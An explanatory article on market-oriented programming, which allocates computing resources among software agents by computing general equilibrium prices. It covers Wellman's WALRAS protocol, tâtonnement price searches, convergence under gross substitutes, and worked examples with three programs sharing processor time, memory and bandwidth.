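# Market-oriented programming: allocating resources among software agents with general equilibrium prices

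## What is market-oriented programming, and what does it take from economics?

Market-oriented programming is a method for dividing scarce resources among computer programs. The designer sets up a small artificial economy in which programs own, buy, sell and use goods such as processor time or capacity on a transport link. The system then computes the prices at which the amount wanted of every good equals the amount available, and each program gets what it would buy at those prices. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the US Air Force's Wright Laboratory and later at the University of Michigan, named the method in the early 1990s. Almost all of its theory comes from general equilibrium analysis, the branch of economics that studies prices in many connected markets at once. The French economist Léon Walras founded this branch in the 1870s.

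The method is meant for systems in which no single program can do all the planning. In a 1992 conference paper, Wellman gave several possible reasons for this. The system's modules may be in different places, hold different information, have different capabilities, or come from different designers. They still need some coordination because their needs overlap. For example, two freight planners, each routing its own cargo, may both plan to use the same congested link, and each will underestimate its costs if it plans as if it had the network to itself. The conditions that divided the planning in the first place usually rule out a central planner that collects all the facts and issues orders.

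The usual definition of market-oriented programming comes from *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (Wellman, 1993), which used the name for solving distributed resource-allocation problems by computing the competitive equilibrium of an artificial economy. An agent here is a software module that acts on its own knowledge and interests. Words like "wants" and "prefers" refer only to the module's computations, so an agent "wants" five units of memory if its maximisation routine returns the number five.

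The name follows "object-oriented" and "agent-oriented" programming. In object-oriented programming, a program consists of modules that send each other messages, and the programmer may put anything inside a module. *Agent-oriented programming* (Shoham, 1993) proposed a narrower version, in which a module's state consists of things like beliefs, capabilities and decisions, and its messages are acts such as informing, requesting and promising. Wellman narrowed object-oriented programming differently, making the modules economic agents that interact through production and exchange. He notes that Lavoie, Baetjer and Tulloh had already used the phrase "market-oriented programming" in 1991 for real markets in which people trade software components.

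Markets inside computers were not new either. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Miller and Drexler described a system in which program objects own storage space and processor time and charge other objects to use them. Wellman added general equilibrium, in which many goods are priced together. Mullen and Wellman, in *A Simple Computational Market for Network Information Services* (1995), saw this as the main difference from other computational markets of the time, since an agent may care about a combination of resources and not just one. For example, a program that needs both memory and processor time cannot sensibly value either one alone.

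### What the designer chooses

To turn a problem into a market, the designer chooses the goods, then the agents that trade them, then how each agent bids. The order matters because the list of goods limits which agents make sense. For example, an agent can sell transport from one town to another only if that transport is one of the goods.

Choosing the goods takes judgment. Mullen and Wellman note that standardised goods simplify each agent's decision but make the market less varied. A designer may therefore merge attributes whose differences hardly matter, such as throughput and reliability, into one measure of bandwidth, while keeping distinctions that do matter, such as where a service is available. Economists had long made such choices. Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, count the same commodity at two places, or on two dates, as two commodities.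 Processor time this morning and processor time tonight can likewise have different prices, so scheduling can be treated as a market problem.

### Consumers, producers and prices

Wellman's agents are of two kinds. A consumer starts with an endowment e, a list of the quantities of each good it owns, and has a utility function u, which ranks the bundles of goods it might end up with. Given a list of prices p, it chooses a bundle x to

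maximise u(x) subject to p·x ≤ p·e.

The dot means multiplying each price by the matching quantity and adding the results. So p·x is the cost of the bundle, and p·e is what the agent would receive if it sold its whole endowment. The economy needs no separate money because an agent's income is the market value of what it owns.

A producer turns some goods into others. Its technology is the set of input and output combinations it can achieve, and it picks the one with the highest profit. With a single output, the producer chooses inputs x and output y to maximise revenue minus the cost of the inputs, subject to y ≤ f(x), where the production function f gives the most it can make from those inputs. For example, a compression module might turn x units of processor time into 2√x units of usable bandwidth. If both goods have the same price, its profit is 2√x − x, which peaks at x = 1. The module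 buys one unit of processor time, sells two units of bandwidth and makes a profit worth one unit of either good. In the theory, consumers own shares in producers and receive the profit as dividends, which add to their income.

In both problems, prices are fixed. An agent that treats them this way is called price-taking, or competitive, because it ignores any effect of its own trades on prices. This is rational for one small trader among thousands. It may not be in a small economy, but Wellman observes that a designer who writes the agents can make them behave competitively anyway.

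An agent's demand function gives the solution to its problem at every possible price, with sales counted as negative demand. The excess demand for a good is the total amount all agents want minus the amount available, so it is positive when the good is short and negative when some goes unused.

A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices p and an allocation x that meet two conditions:

1. Each agent's part of x solves that agent's own problem at prices p.
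2. For every good, the total the agents consume, with producers' output counted as negative consumption, equals the total endowment.

Arrow and Debreu relax the second condition slightly by letting supply exceed demand for a good whose price is zero, since its price can't fall any further. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026) applies this definition, including the allowance for unused capacity, to markets in which AI agents trade. Garnier (2026), in *A General Equilibrium Theory of Orchestrated AI Agent Systems*, treats agents built on large language models as the producers and the program that assigns them work as the only consumer. His paper offers proofs but no experiments.

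### An economy of three programs

For example, three programs might share a machine. A owns 10 units of processor time, B owns 10 units of memory and C owns 10 units of bandwidth. A uses processor time and memory, B uses memory and bandwidth, and C uses bandwidth and processor time. Each program spends half its income on each of the two resources it uses.

That spending rule follows from a utility function. Suppose A's utility is √(x1·x2), where x1 is its processor time and x2 its memory, and its income is m. If A buys x1 units of processor time at price p1, it has m − p1·x1 left for memory, which buys (m − p1·x1)/p2 units at price p2. Utility is highest when the product x1·(m − p1·x1)/p2 is largest, which happens when p1·x1 = m/2. A therefore spends half its income on each good, whatever the prices. B and C have the same function over their own pairs of goods.

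Write p1, p2 and p3 for the prices of processor time, memory and bandwidth. A's income is 10·p1, so it spends 5·p1 on processor time, which buys exactly 5 units, and 5·p1 on memory, which buys 5·p1/p2. The same steps for B and C give every demand:

| Agent | Income | Processor time | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10·p1 | 5 | 5·p1/p2 | 0 |
| B | 10·p2 | 0 | 5 | 5·p2/p3 |
| C | 10·p3 | 5·p3/p1 | 0 | 5 |
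| Available | | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Each market clears when its column adds up to 10:

- processor time: 5 + 5·p3/p1 = 10, so p1 = p3
- memory: 5·p1/p2 + 5 = 10, so p2 = p1
- bandwidth: 5·p2/p3 + 5 = 10, so p3 = p2

All three prices are equal. Each agent keeps 5 units of its own good and buys 5 units of the other good it uses, which raises its utility from 0 to 5.

No two of these agents could have reached this allocation by swapping with each other. A needs B's memory, but B has no use for A's processor time, and the same mismatch holds between B and C and between C and A. The goods have to move in a ring, with memory going from B to A, processor time from A to C, and bandwidth from C to B. With a common set of prices, each agent sells to whoever is buying and doesn't need to know that the ring exists.

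Other prices leave some markets out of balance. If the price of processor time doubles, so that the prices are 2, 1 and 1, A's income doubles too. A now wants 10 units of memory and B still wants 5, but the stock is only 10. C can afford only 2.5 units of processor time, so 2.5 units go unused. The bandwidth market clears. The excess demands for processor time, memory and bandwidth are −2.5, 5 and 0, and their values at these prices are −5, 5 and 0, which sum to zero. The sum is always zero because every agent spends exactly its income. This is Walras's law, and it means that when two of the three markets clear, the third clears too.

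For the same reason, the three conditions fix only the ratios between prices. Prices of 1, 1, 1 and prices of 7, 7, 7 give the same allocation, because multiplying every price by seven also multiplies every income by seven. Arrow and Debreu choose one set of prices by making them sum to 1, which here makes each price one third. A designer can instead set one good's price to 1 and measure the others against it.

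When the demand functions are listed in a table, the prices can be found with a line of algebra. In a distributed system, no single program has all the demand functions, so an auctioneer program has to search for the prices using the agents' bids.

### What the theorems promise a designer

Wellman lists the "classical" assumptions that guarantee an equilibrium exists. Utility and production functions must be continuous, with no sudden jumps; more of a good must never hurt; and the functions must be concave, so that each extra unit adds no more than the one before. When these conditions hold strictly, the equilibrium is also unique. Concavity in production rules out increasing returns to scale, where doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Suppose the compression module instead turned x units of processor time into x² units of bandwidth. At any positive prices, its profit would grow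 without limit as x grew. A price-taking module would then demand an infinite amount of processor time, and no price could clear that market. Start-up costs, such as loading a large program before the first result appears, cause a milder form of the same problem.

Arrow and Debreu's first existence theorem also assumes that every agent starts with some of every good. The three programs don't satisfy this assumption, since each owns only one good, but their economy still has an equilibrium, so the assumption is not necessary. Arrow and Debreu themselves call it "clearly unrealistic". It ensures that every agent has something to sell at a positive price. In the three-program economy, the agents' demands ensure this instead, because if any good's price were zero, some agent with income would ask for an unlimited amount of it.

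Market-oriented programming mainly borrows two results about equilibria from economics, the fundamental theorems of welfare economics. By the first, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no reallocation can make one agent better off without making another worse off. Geanakoplos, in *Kenneth Arrow's Contributions to General Equilibrium*, ranks its proof as the most important argument in neoclassical economics, and it takes a few lines. The average of two numbers is never smaller than the square root of their product, so when all three prices are 1, a bundle that gives A a utility of 5 must cost at least 10, and a bundle that gives A more than 5 must cost more than 10. The same goes for B and C. If some reallocation helped one of them and hurt neither of the others, the three new bundles would together cost more than 30, which is impossible because the economy contains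 only 30 units of goods at a price of 1 each.

The argument requires neither concavity nor calculus. Geanakoplos recounts that older proofs assumed everyone consumes a little of everything, and that Arrow saw the problem with this during a talk about housing, since most people live in just one kind of house. The assumption fails even more clearly for software agents, since agent A uses no bandwidth. The theorem does require agents that take prices as given and can always benefit from a little more of something, and a market for everything through which they affect each other. If two modules slow each other down by sharing a cache, and the cache is not among the goods, the theorem's guarantee no longer holds, so the list of goods is the designer's riskiest choice.

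Pareto optimality is also a weak standard. An allocation that gives A all the processor time and memory, and leaves B and C with bandwidth they cannot use by itself, is Pareto optimal too.

By the second welfare theorem, any feasible Pareto optimum is a competitive equilibrium for some starting endowments, given the convexity assumptions. Suppose A runs the urgent job and the designer wants it to have 8 units each of processor time and memory. Before trading starts, the designer moves 6 units of memory from B to A. The prices of processor time, memory and bandwidth then settle in the ratio 5:5:2. A's endowment is worth 80, which buys exactly 8 units of each. B's and C's endowments are worth 20 each. B ends with 2 units of memory and 5 of bandwidth, and C with 5 of bandwidth and 2 of processor time. C is much worse off, even though its endowment did not change, because the price of the bandwidth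 it sells has fallen relative to the price of the processor time it buys.

Wellman thought the two theorems seemed to offer just what a designer needs: a bound on how bad the outcome can be, and a way to steer it by arranging the economy beforehand. The first theorem gives the bound whenever its assumptions hold. Steering is harder. Finding that six units was the right amount to move required all three utility functions, which a distributed system keeps apart, and the second theorem guarantees that suitable endowments exist without giving any way to find them. A designer who lacks that information can still adjust endowments by trial and error, running the market again each time, and every equilibrium will at least be Pareto optimal.

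## How do the agents and the auctioneer find clearing prices?

The oldest method is trial and error. Léon Walras called it tâtonnement, French for "groping". An auctioneer program announces a price for every good, and the agents reply with the quantities they would buy or sell at those prices. The auctioneer then raises the price of each good that is short and lowers the price of each good in surplus. Nobody trades until the adjustments stop. Wellman writes the usual version as

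p(t+1) = p(t) + α·z(t),

where p(t) is the list of prices in round t, z(t) is the list of excess demands at those prices, and α is a small positive number that controls how far the prices move.

Suppose the auctioneer for the three programs starts with prices of 1, 2 and 4 for processor time, memory and bandwidth. C's 10 units of bandwidth are worth 40, so it spends 20 on processor time and asks for 20 units. A keeps 5 units of processor time, so the total is 25 against a stock of 10, an excess demand of 15. At these prices A can spend only 5 on memory, which buys 2.5 units. B keeps 5 units, so 2.5 units of memory go unused. Bandwidth also has a surplus of 2.5 units. With α = 0.1, the new prices are 2.5, 1.75 and 3.75.

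| Round | Prices (processor time, memory, bandwidth) | Excess demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 4 | 15, −2.5, −2.5 |
| 1 | 2.5, 1.75, 3.75 | 2.5, 2.14, −2.67 |
| 2 | 2.75, 1.96, 3.48 | 1.33, 2, −2.18 |
| 7 | 2.96, 2.65, 2.83 | −0.22, 0.59, −0.33 |

The auctioneer cut the price of memory in the first round because memory was in surplus, but one round later memory was short. The price of processor time had risen, which made A richer, and A spends half its income on memory. The search takes many rounds because of side effects like this. In this case they die out, and all three prices settle near 2.82.

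The step size α needs care. With α = 1, the first step would give prices of 16, −0.5 and 1.5, and the agents' demand functions make no sense at a negative price. With a tiny α the search crawls. Because doubling every price leaves demands unchanged, a given α also moves high prices proportionally less than low ones. Many later versions therefore multiply. Cheung and Cole (2018), in *Amortized Analysis of Asynchronous Price Dynamics*, use the rule

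new price = old price × (1 + λ·min(z, 1)),

with excess demand z measured as a fraction of supply. If λ = 1/6, prices of 1, 2 and 4 become 1.17, 1.92 and 3.83. The cap at 1 keeps a large shortage from throwing the price far off, and no price can fall to zero, since a surplus is never larger than the whole supply.

Both rules set a good's price from that good's own excess demand, so the single auctioneer can be split into one program per good. Researchers are still looking for rules with this property in harder markets, such as markets for chores, where agents dislike the items and are paid to take them. *Tâtonnement Dynamics for Fisher Markets with Chores* (2025) gives a two-chore example in which the additive rule drives prices away from the equilibrium. One fix subtracts the average excess demand from each chore's own, but the programs must then share information. *Fully Distributed Tâtonnement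 for Chores Markets* (Chaudhury, Kroer and Mehta, 2026) avoids this sharing with a multiplicative rule, which often ran ten times faster in experiments.

### Why not solve the equations directly?

When Wellman built his system, economists already had algorithms for computing equilibria, including Herbert Scarf's fixed-point methods. These collect every agent's optimisation problem and every market-clearing condition, then solve them together. This suits economists who study tax or trade policy, because they have the whole model on one computer.

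In a distributed system, the solver would be the central planner that the designer had ruled out. Wellman objects that searching over complete bundles of goods undoes the benefit of splitting a complicated activity into separate goods. He also wants each agent's utility function, technology and bidding policy to stay private, so that a designer can admit agents that other people wrote. A producer that can double its output by doubling its inputs earns zero profit in equilibrium, but Wellman says that using this fact as a shortcut in the search could count as cheating, since the auctions are not supposed to have information about the kind of technology a producer has.

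The objection is still made against newer solvers. *Accelerated Price Adjustment for Fisher Markets with Exact Recovery of Competitive Equilibrium* (2025) criticises newer centralised methods, which it says rule out parallel computation and must solve a computationally demanding subproblem at every step.

### The WALRAS protocol

WALRAS is the name of both Wellman's programming environment for artificial economies and the price-finding algorithm inside it. Cheng and Wellman (1995), in *The WALRAS Algorithm*, point out that the algorithm is closer to Walras's own idea than the textbook formula, which came from Paul Samuelson in 1947. Walras imagined adjusting one market at a time. The first price changes until supply equals demand in its market, while all other prices stay fixed. The second price then changes in the same way, which usually unbalances the first market, and the process continues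 through the remaining markets in repeated rounds. He thought each round would probably end closer to equilibrium, because a good's own price has a strong direct effect on its demand, while the effects of other prices are indirect and may partly cancel out.

WALRAS runs a separate auction for each good. An agent's bid is a curve, which gives the quantity it would buy or sell at every possible price of that good, on the assumption that all other prices stay as they are. In symbols, agent i's bid for good j is the function

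x_ij(p_j) = the quantity of good j in i's best bundle at prices (p_j, current prices of everything else).

An agent needs to deal only with the auctions for goods it uses, makes or owns, and it need not know that other agents exist. The auctions don't communicate with each other.

With starting prices of 1, 2 and 4, a run on the three programs goes as follows.

1. **Processor time.** A offers to sell 5 units at any price. C bids the curve 20/p1, because half its income is 20. The auction adds the curves and looks for the price at which 20/p1 − 5 = 0, which is 4.
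2. **Memory.** A had bid 5/p2 when its processor time was worth 1 a unit. That bid is now stale, because A's income has risen from 10 to 40. A sends the new curve 20/p2. B offers 5 units, and the market clears at 4.
3. **Bandwidth.** B's old curve was 10/p3, and its new one is 20/p3. C offers 5 units. The clearing price is 4, which is already the posted price, so no other bid becomes stale and the run ends.

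The prices are now 4, 4 and 4, which is an equilibrium because only the ratios matter.

Each auction finds its clearing price by binary search. For processor time, it might start with the range from 0 to 10 and try the midpoint, 5. C's curve gives a demand of 4 against A's offer of 5, so the price is too high, and the auction discards the upper half. It then tries 2.5, finds a shortage of 3, and discards everything below 2.5. Each try halves the range, so ten tries narrow it to about 0.01. The search works if total demand is continuous and falls as the price rises. Otherwise, the auction may post a price that doesn't clear the market.

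The auctions post current prices on what Wellman calls a "tote board", after the display of betting odds at a racetrack. Each agent keeps an agenda, a list of goods for which it must send a new bid. When the price of one good changes, the agent adds to its agenda the other goods whose demand depends on that price. Its bid for the repriced good itself stays valid, since the curve already covers every price of that good. The whole protocol fits in a few lines:

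```
post a random price for every good
put every good that an agent trades on its agenda

repeat:
    each agent, when its turn comes:
        take a good j from the agenda
        compute demand for j at every price of j,
            holding other prices at their posted values
        send the curve to auction j

    each auction j, if new curves have arrived:
        add up the latest curve from every agent
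        find the price where the sum is zero
        post the price

    each agent, if the price of good j has changed:
        add the other goods this affects to the agenda

until all agendas are empty and no auction has a new curve
```

In practice the run stops when the changes fall below a preset tolerance. This is easy to check on a single machine, but separate machines need extra messages to check it because an auction has access to its own bids but not to the agents' agendas.

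WALRAS therefore differs from textbook tâtonnement in two ways. Its agents send whole curves instead of single quantities, and each auction moves one price directly to its clearing point instead of adjusting all prices slightly. In tâtonnement, every trial price requires a round of messages between the auctioneer and the agents, whereas an auction that holds the curves can try any number of prices without sending messages. Each agent does more work per bid, because it must solve its optimisation problem for many prices of the same good. Cheng and Wellman consider this a small burden, since a few points describe most curves well enough.

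### What happens when agents act on old prices

The run above reached equilibrium in one pass because each market cleared with bids based on the latest prices. If all three auctions instead clear at the same moment, using bids that the agents computed from the previous round's prices, the prices go from 1, 2 and 4 to 4, 1 and 2, then to 2, 4 and 1, then back to 1, 2 and 4, and repeat this cycle forever.

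In this economy, the clearing price of processor time always equals the current price of bandwidth, because C, the only buyer, pays with bandwidth. Likewise, the clearing price of memory equals the current price of processor time, and the clearing price of bandwidth equals the current price of memory. If all three prices update at once, the values 1, 2 and 4 just rotate among the three resources.

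Clearing the markets one at a time does not always make prices converge. If the auctions run in the opposite order, with bandwidth first, then memory, then processor time, the prices are 2, 1 and 2 after the first round, 1, 2 and 1 after the second, and 2, 1 and 2 again after the third. Walras hoped that each round would end closer to equilibrium, but here the prices alternate even though every bid is up to date.

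Fixing one price at 1 ends both cycles, because the other prices then adjust toward one that doesn't change. If processor time always costs 1, clearing the other two markets at once gives prices of 1, 1 and 2 in the first round and 1, 1 and 1 in the second. Clearing them in the opposite order also takes two rounds. The processor-time market needs no auction, since by Walras's law it clears when the other two do. Moving each price only halfway to its clearing point also works. Simultaneous updates then give 2.5, 1.5 and 3, followed by 2.75, 2 and 2.25, and all three prices eventually settle at 2.33.

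Wellman saw similar oscillation when he ran a synchronised version of WALRAS. All the agents reacted to the same imbalance at once and overcorrected it, then overcorrected the other way in the next round. His remedy was to randomise the order of bidding, so that agents tend to work on different markets at any moment and each reacts to changes that others have already made. In the three-program economy, if the auctions clear one at a time, chosen at random and with fresh bids, the prices become equal after four clearings on average, even with no price fixed.

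The single-machine version of WALRAS randomises the agents' turns. Cheng and Wellman have each agent send zero, one or two bids per cycle, with equal probability. If an agent sends no new bid for a good, the auction keeps its last one. A single auction may therefore add up curves that rest on prices from different times. At time t, auction j chooses its price p_j to solve

Σ_i x_ij(p_j ; other prices at time t − s_i) = 0,

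where s_i is the age of the information behind agent i's bid. Cheng and Wellman proved that the prices still converge under certain conditions, which include gross substitutes. Their proof doesn't depend on the particular odds, as long as every bid eventually gets an update. In a real distributed system, the delays come from the network and the agents' own speeds, so the designer doesn't need to simulate them.

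*Discrete Price Updates Yield Fast Convergence in Ongoing Markets with Finite Warehouses* (2010) described asynchronous price updates as new to the best of its authors' knowledge, though Cheng and Wellman had studied them fifteen years earlier. That line of work did add a way to do without the auctioneer. Trade is continuous, and each seller keeps a warehouse that absorbs temporary gaps between supply and demand. The seller sets its price from the change in its own stock since its last update. Cheung and Cole proved that such updates converge for some common families of utility functions. For markets in which all buyers treat the goods as complements, their guarantee holds for a step-size parameter λ up to 1/25.5 when sellers act on outdated information, against 1/6 when all prices move together on current information. The guarantee therefore requires steps about four times smaller when information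 is outdated, but both bounds are sufficient conditions, so larger steps may work too.

*Market Dynamics of Best-Response with Lookahead* (Dvijotham, Rabani and Schulman, 2016) studies Fisher markets with gross substitutes. Buyers in a Fisher market arrive with fixed budgets of money instead of goods to sell, and this difference affects whether prices cycle. In the paper's model, each seller jumps straight to the price that maximises its own revenue, given what it expects the others to charge. Its good just sells out at that price, so the updates resemble WALRAS's, with no damping. The paper proves that prices converge even when all sellers move at once.

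Their proof requires that when all other prices double, a seller's best price less than doubles. Fixed budgets ensure this condition holds because buyers don't get richer as prices rise. In the three-program economy, incomes double along with prices, so each clearing price exactly doubles, and an error can travel around the ring without shrinking. If the programs had fixed sums of money instead, each would spend half on each of its two goods whatever the other prices were, and all three markets would clear in the first round.

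Oscillation can come from constant returns to scale as well as from old prices. Suppose a producer makes exactly two units of bandwidth from each unit of processor time, at any scale. Its best plan is to produce without limit if the price of bandwidth is more than half the price of processor time, and to produce nothing if it is less. A producer that bids this way swings between the extremes forever. Wellman notes that Samuelson found and solved this problem in 1949, when he considered using markets to solve linear programming problems. In WALRAS, such producers raise or lower their output a little at a time, in proportion to their current profit or loss.

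### Bidding one point at a time

Some agents need a lot of computation to produce a whole demand curve. A planner that must solve a large routing problem to find its demand at one price may not have time to solve twenty for each bid. Cheng and Wellman tested incremental bidding, which takes less computation because an agent updates only one point of its curve at a time. The auction stores the curve as a list of price and quantity pairs and joins neighbouring points with straight lines. At each turn the agent picks a price near the current one, computes its demand there, and adds the point. Any earlier point that would make the curve slope upwards is deleted. The curve therefore contains points computed in different rounds.

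Incremental bidding reached equilibrium in all one hundred random economies tested, each with five consumers and five goods that were gross substitutes. It took about 70 times as many cycles as full curves did to bring total excess demand below 0.1 units, roughly a thousandth of the total stock. If a full curve takes ten optimisations, incremental bidding needs only about seven times as many optimisations in total, but it still sends about 70 times as many messages. It makes sense mainly when agents can't compute a curve.

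Agents must also add a small random shift to the price before computing a new point. When they used the exact current price, the process usually got stuck away from equilibrium. This was probably because the auction received no new information about demand at other prices, so its price adjustments had to rely on old points.

### Adjusting all the prices together, or the allocation

Fredrik Ygge and Hans Akkermans, who designed computational markets for electricity, wanted faster searches. Ygge, Akkermans and colleagues (1999), in *The HOMEBOTS System and Field Test*, update all prices at once with Newton's method:

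new p = p − s·(∇z)⁻¹·z.

Here ∇z is a table of how much each excess demand changes when each price changes, and s is a step size. Unlike tâtonnement, the method accounts for the effect of each price change on every market. Near the equilibrium, the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each round, whereas other computational markets of the time cut the error only by a constant factor per round. Ygge and colleagues report that their simulated markets usually needed only a few rounds.

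Far from equilibrium, a full Newton step can produce unusable prices. In the three-program economy, with processor time fixed at 1, a full step from prices of 1, 2 and 4 would set the price of memory to 0 and the price of bandwidth to −4. The algorithm therefore reduces s when needed, and a quarter of the step gives usable prices of 1, 1.5 and 2. The method is also less decentralised than WALRAS, because the auctioneer must know how demand for each good responds to every other good's price. Ygge and colleagues arranged auctioneers in a hierarchy to spread the computation.

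None of these searches produces a usable allocation until it finishes. For example, at prices of 1, 2 and 4, the three programs ask for 25 units of processor time when only 10 exist. One remedy is to let agents trade before prices settle. Cheng and Wellman note that this often makes the process more stable, but agents then have more reason to bid strategically, because temporary prices affect what they get. An agent may also commit to production that turns out to be wasteful at the final prices.

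Ygge and Akkermans offer two alternatives in *Duality in Multi-Commodity Market Computations*. The simpler one, PROPORTION, stops the search early and scales the requests to fit. If sellers offer 10 units in total and buyers ask for 16, the sellers sell everything they offered and each buyer gets 10/16 of its request. In the examples they analysed, a good approximation to equilibrium typically took 85 rounds. Stopping after 5 rounds and scaling gave 99.47% of the average gain in utility, and stopping after 10 gave 99.96%.

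Their other proposal, a resource-oriented algorithm, reverses the roles of prices and quantities. The auctioneer proposes an allocation, and each agent replies with the price it would pay for a little more of each good. The auctioneer then shifts some of each good to the agents that reported higher prices for it, until all agents report the same price for that good.

For example, two programs might share 10 units of processor time. Both also hold money, and they value x units at 8·ln(x) and 2·ln(x). The price each would pay for a little more is the slope of its value function, 8/x or 2/x. The auctioneer starts by giving each program 5 units and moves one unit at a time:

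| Allocation | First program's price | Second program's price |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 6 and 4 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| 7 and 3 | 1.14 | 0.67 |
| 8 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The programs would have bought exactly 8 and 2 units at a price of 1, so this allocation is the competitive equilibrium. Ygge and Akkermans's own algorithm takes larger steps, sized by how quickly each agent's price falls as its holding grows. It would move all three units at once in this example.

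Every row of the table adds up to 10, so the system can stop at any time and use the current allocation. Each agent's calculation is often easier too, since finding the slope of a value function at one point takes less work than finding the best bundle at given prices. Ygge and Akkermans acknowledge that the method does not suit every market. In the three-program economy, for example, A starts with processor time and no memory, and with its utility function √(x1·x2) it would pay an unlimited price for the first small amount of memory. The auctioneer would have to start from a different allocation, in which every program holds a little of each good it uses.

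## When does the process reach an equilibrium, and when does it fail?

Whether a price search reaches an equilibrium depends mostly on how the price of one good affects demand for the others. Equilibrium is easiest to reach in an economy of gross substitutes, where raising one price, with the rest fixed, never lowers demand for any other good. Two interchangeable processors are gross substitutes because a program switches to one when the other gets too expensive. The three-program economy also qualifies. When the price of processor time rises, A's income rises and it buys more memory, and the only demand that falls is C's demand for processor time. The substitutes are called "gross" because the definition counts income effects like this one as well as direct switching.

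Complements violate the condition. If a program needs one unit of memory for every unit of processor time, a higher memory price lowers its demand for processor time.

### Why gross substitutes are enough

Block, Arrow and Hurwicz (1959) proved in *On the Stability of the Competitive Equilibrium, II* that tâtonnement reaches an equilibrium from any starting prices when all goods are gross substitutes. Negishi (1962) outlines two of their proofs in *The Stability of a Competitive Economy*. The more intuitive one tracks the most overpriced good.

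Under gross substitutes, the good with the highest ratio of current price to equilibrium price cannot be short, and the good with the lowest ratio cannot be in surplus. In the three-program economy, equilibrium prices are equal, so at prices of 1, 2 and 4 the good with the highest ratio is bandwidth. Demand matches supply at the equilibrium prices 4, 4 and 4. At the current prices, bandwidth costs the same but the other two goods are cheaper, which cannot raise demand for bandwidth. Bandwidth therefore cannot be short, and in fact 2.5 units go unused. The same comparison with 1, 1 and 1 shows that processor time, the most underpriced good, cannot be in surplus, and it is in fact 15 units short.

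The auctioneer therefore always cuts the most overpriced good and raises the most underpriced one, so the range of ratios narrows. Goods in between can move the wrong way for a while, as memory did when its price fell from 2 to 1.75. The argument also shows that only one set of price ratios can clear all the markets, because the most overpriced good in any other set would have to be in surplus. (Strictly, the proof assumes that a higher price for one good raises the demand for every other. Negishi cites later papers that extend it to the weaker condition used here.)

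Block and colleagues allow any rule that raises the price of a good in short supply and lowers the price of a good in surplus, as long as the speed of adjustment varies continuously with excess demand. They assume that prices adjust in continuous time, so a price can't jump past its target. If prices adjust in rounds instead, it can do so when the steps are too large. In *Tractable General Equilibrium*, Goktas, Chura and colleagues (2025) credit Codenotti and co-authors with the first proof that, under gross substitutes, a process with rounds gets close to equilibrium in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the economy.

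### The proof for WALRAS

The 1959 theorem does not cover WALRAS, whose auctions jump to clearing prices and add up bids based on prices from different times. Cheng and Wellman covered this case using a game theory result that the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published in 1991.

1. **The auctions are the players.** Each auction sets the price of its own good, between 0 and 1. Its payoff is minus the size of its excess demand, so the best it can get is zero, when its market clears. The bidding agents are not players, since they only compute demands. If no auction can improve its payoff by changing its own price, every market clears and the prices are a competitive equilibrium.

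2. **Prices pull each other in the same direction.** Under gross substitutes, a rise in other prices leaves the demand for memory the same or higher, so the clearing price of memory stays the same or rises too. Game theorists call this strategic complementarity. Gross substitutes also leave the game with only one equilibrium.

3. **Each clearing price is a reasonable reply to past prices.** Suppose that one agent's current bid for memory assumes a bandwidth price of 0.3 and another's assumes 0.5. Make two lists, one with the highest price of every other good that any current bid assumes, and one with the lowest. At the posted price of memory, demand would be at least as large as supply if every agent had used the high list, and no larger than supply if every agent had used the low list. The posted price therefore lies between the prices that would clear the market in those two cases. Cheng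 and Wellman express this by calling it a best reply to a gamble between the two lists.

4. **Old prices stop mattering.** An agent may send no bids in a given cycle, but the chance that it never updates a particular bid is zero. Eventually both lists contain only recent prices. Milgrom and Roberts use the name "adaptive learning" for any process in which players' moves make sense as replies to others' recent moves. They proved that if a game has strategic complementarity and a single equilibrium, every such process converges to it.

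Roughly, if all recent prices lie within some band, the next clearing prices lie within a narrower band, and the band eventually shrinks to a point. The proof does not establish how quickly this happens.

The guarantee also needs a single equilibrium in prices, not just in price ratios. If none of the three programs' prices is fixed, any three equal prices clear the markets, so the game has infinitely many equilibria. This is why the three-program prices could rotate forever when all the auctions cleared at once, even though the goods are gross substitutes. Cheng and Wellman assume that every good is in surplus at its highest allowed price, whatever the other prices are. An economy in which only ratios matter can't satisfy this assumption unless some price outside the game is fixed, so a designer who wants the guarantee should fix one price.

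### What happened in the experiments

Cheng and Wellman tested the algorithm on random economies of consumers with constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) utility functions:

u(x) = (α1·x1^ρ + … + αk·xk^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ sets how easily one good replaces another. When ρ is near 1, the goods are almost interchangeable. As ρ approaches 0, the agent spends a fixed share of its income on each good, as the three programs do. When ρ is strongly negative, the agent wants the goods in nearly fixed proportions. The goods are gross substitutes whenever ρ is between 0 and 1.

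The first test used ρ = 0.5 and one hundred economies, each with seven goods, seven consumers, and about 220 units of goods on average. Cheng and Wellman added up the shortages and surpluses across all goods. The median total fell steeply in the first few cycles, then at a steady percentage rate, and began to level off after around 150 cycles. An agent needs about seven cycles to bid once on every good, so 150 cycles is about twenty full rounds of bidding.

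They then lowered ρ from 0.5 to −10 in steps of 0.25. For each value they generated two economies with five goods, one with five consumers and one with seven. All the economies with ρ above −2 reached equilibrium, including those whose goods were mild complements, which the proof does not cover. Few did at strongly negative values. The nine economies that had not settled after 5,000 cycles all had seven consumers and a ρ of −2 or below.

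Some other runs stopped at prices that did not clear the markets. In practice this is worse than prices that never settle, because the run looks finished, so a designer should check the excess demands as well as the prices. The boundary at ρ = −2 is rough because only two economies were tested at each value of ρ.

Cheng and Wellman give a partial explanation of why mild complements do little harm. Only total demand has to satisfy gross substitutes, and one agent's complements can disappear in the total. When all consumers have the same CES function with equal weights, the condition for a good is

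(its share of the economy's wealth) > r · (its share of spending), where r = ρ/(ρ − 1).

At an equilibrium, a good's wealth share equals its spending share, since consumers buy exactly what exists. Because r is always below 1, the condition holds there however negative ρ is, but the margin shrinks as ρ becomes more negative. At ρ = −1, r is 0.5, so a good's wealth share can fall to half its spending share before the condition fails. At ρ = −10, r is 0.91, and the condition fails once the wealth share is about 9% below the spending share. When consumers have different tastes, there isn't even this margin, and only then can the process fail completely.

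### Scarf's counterexample

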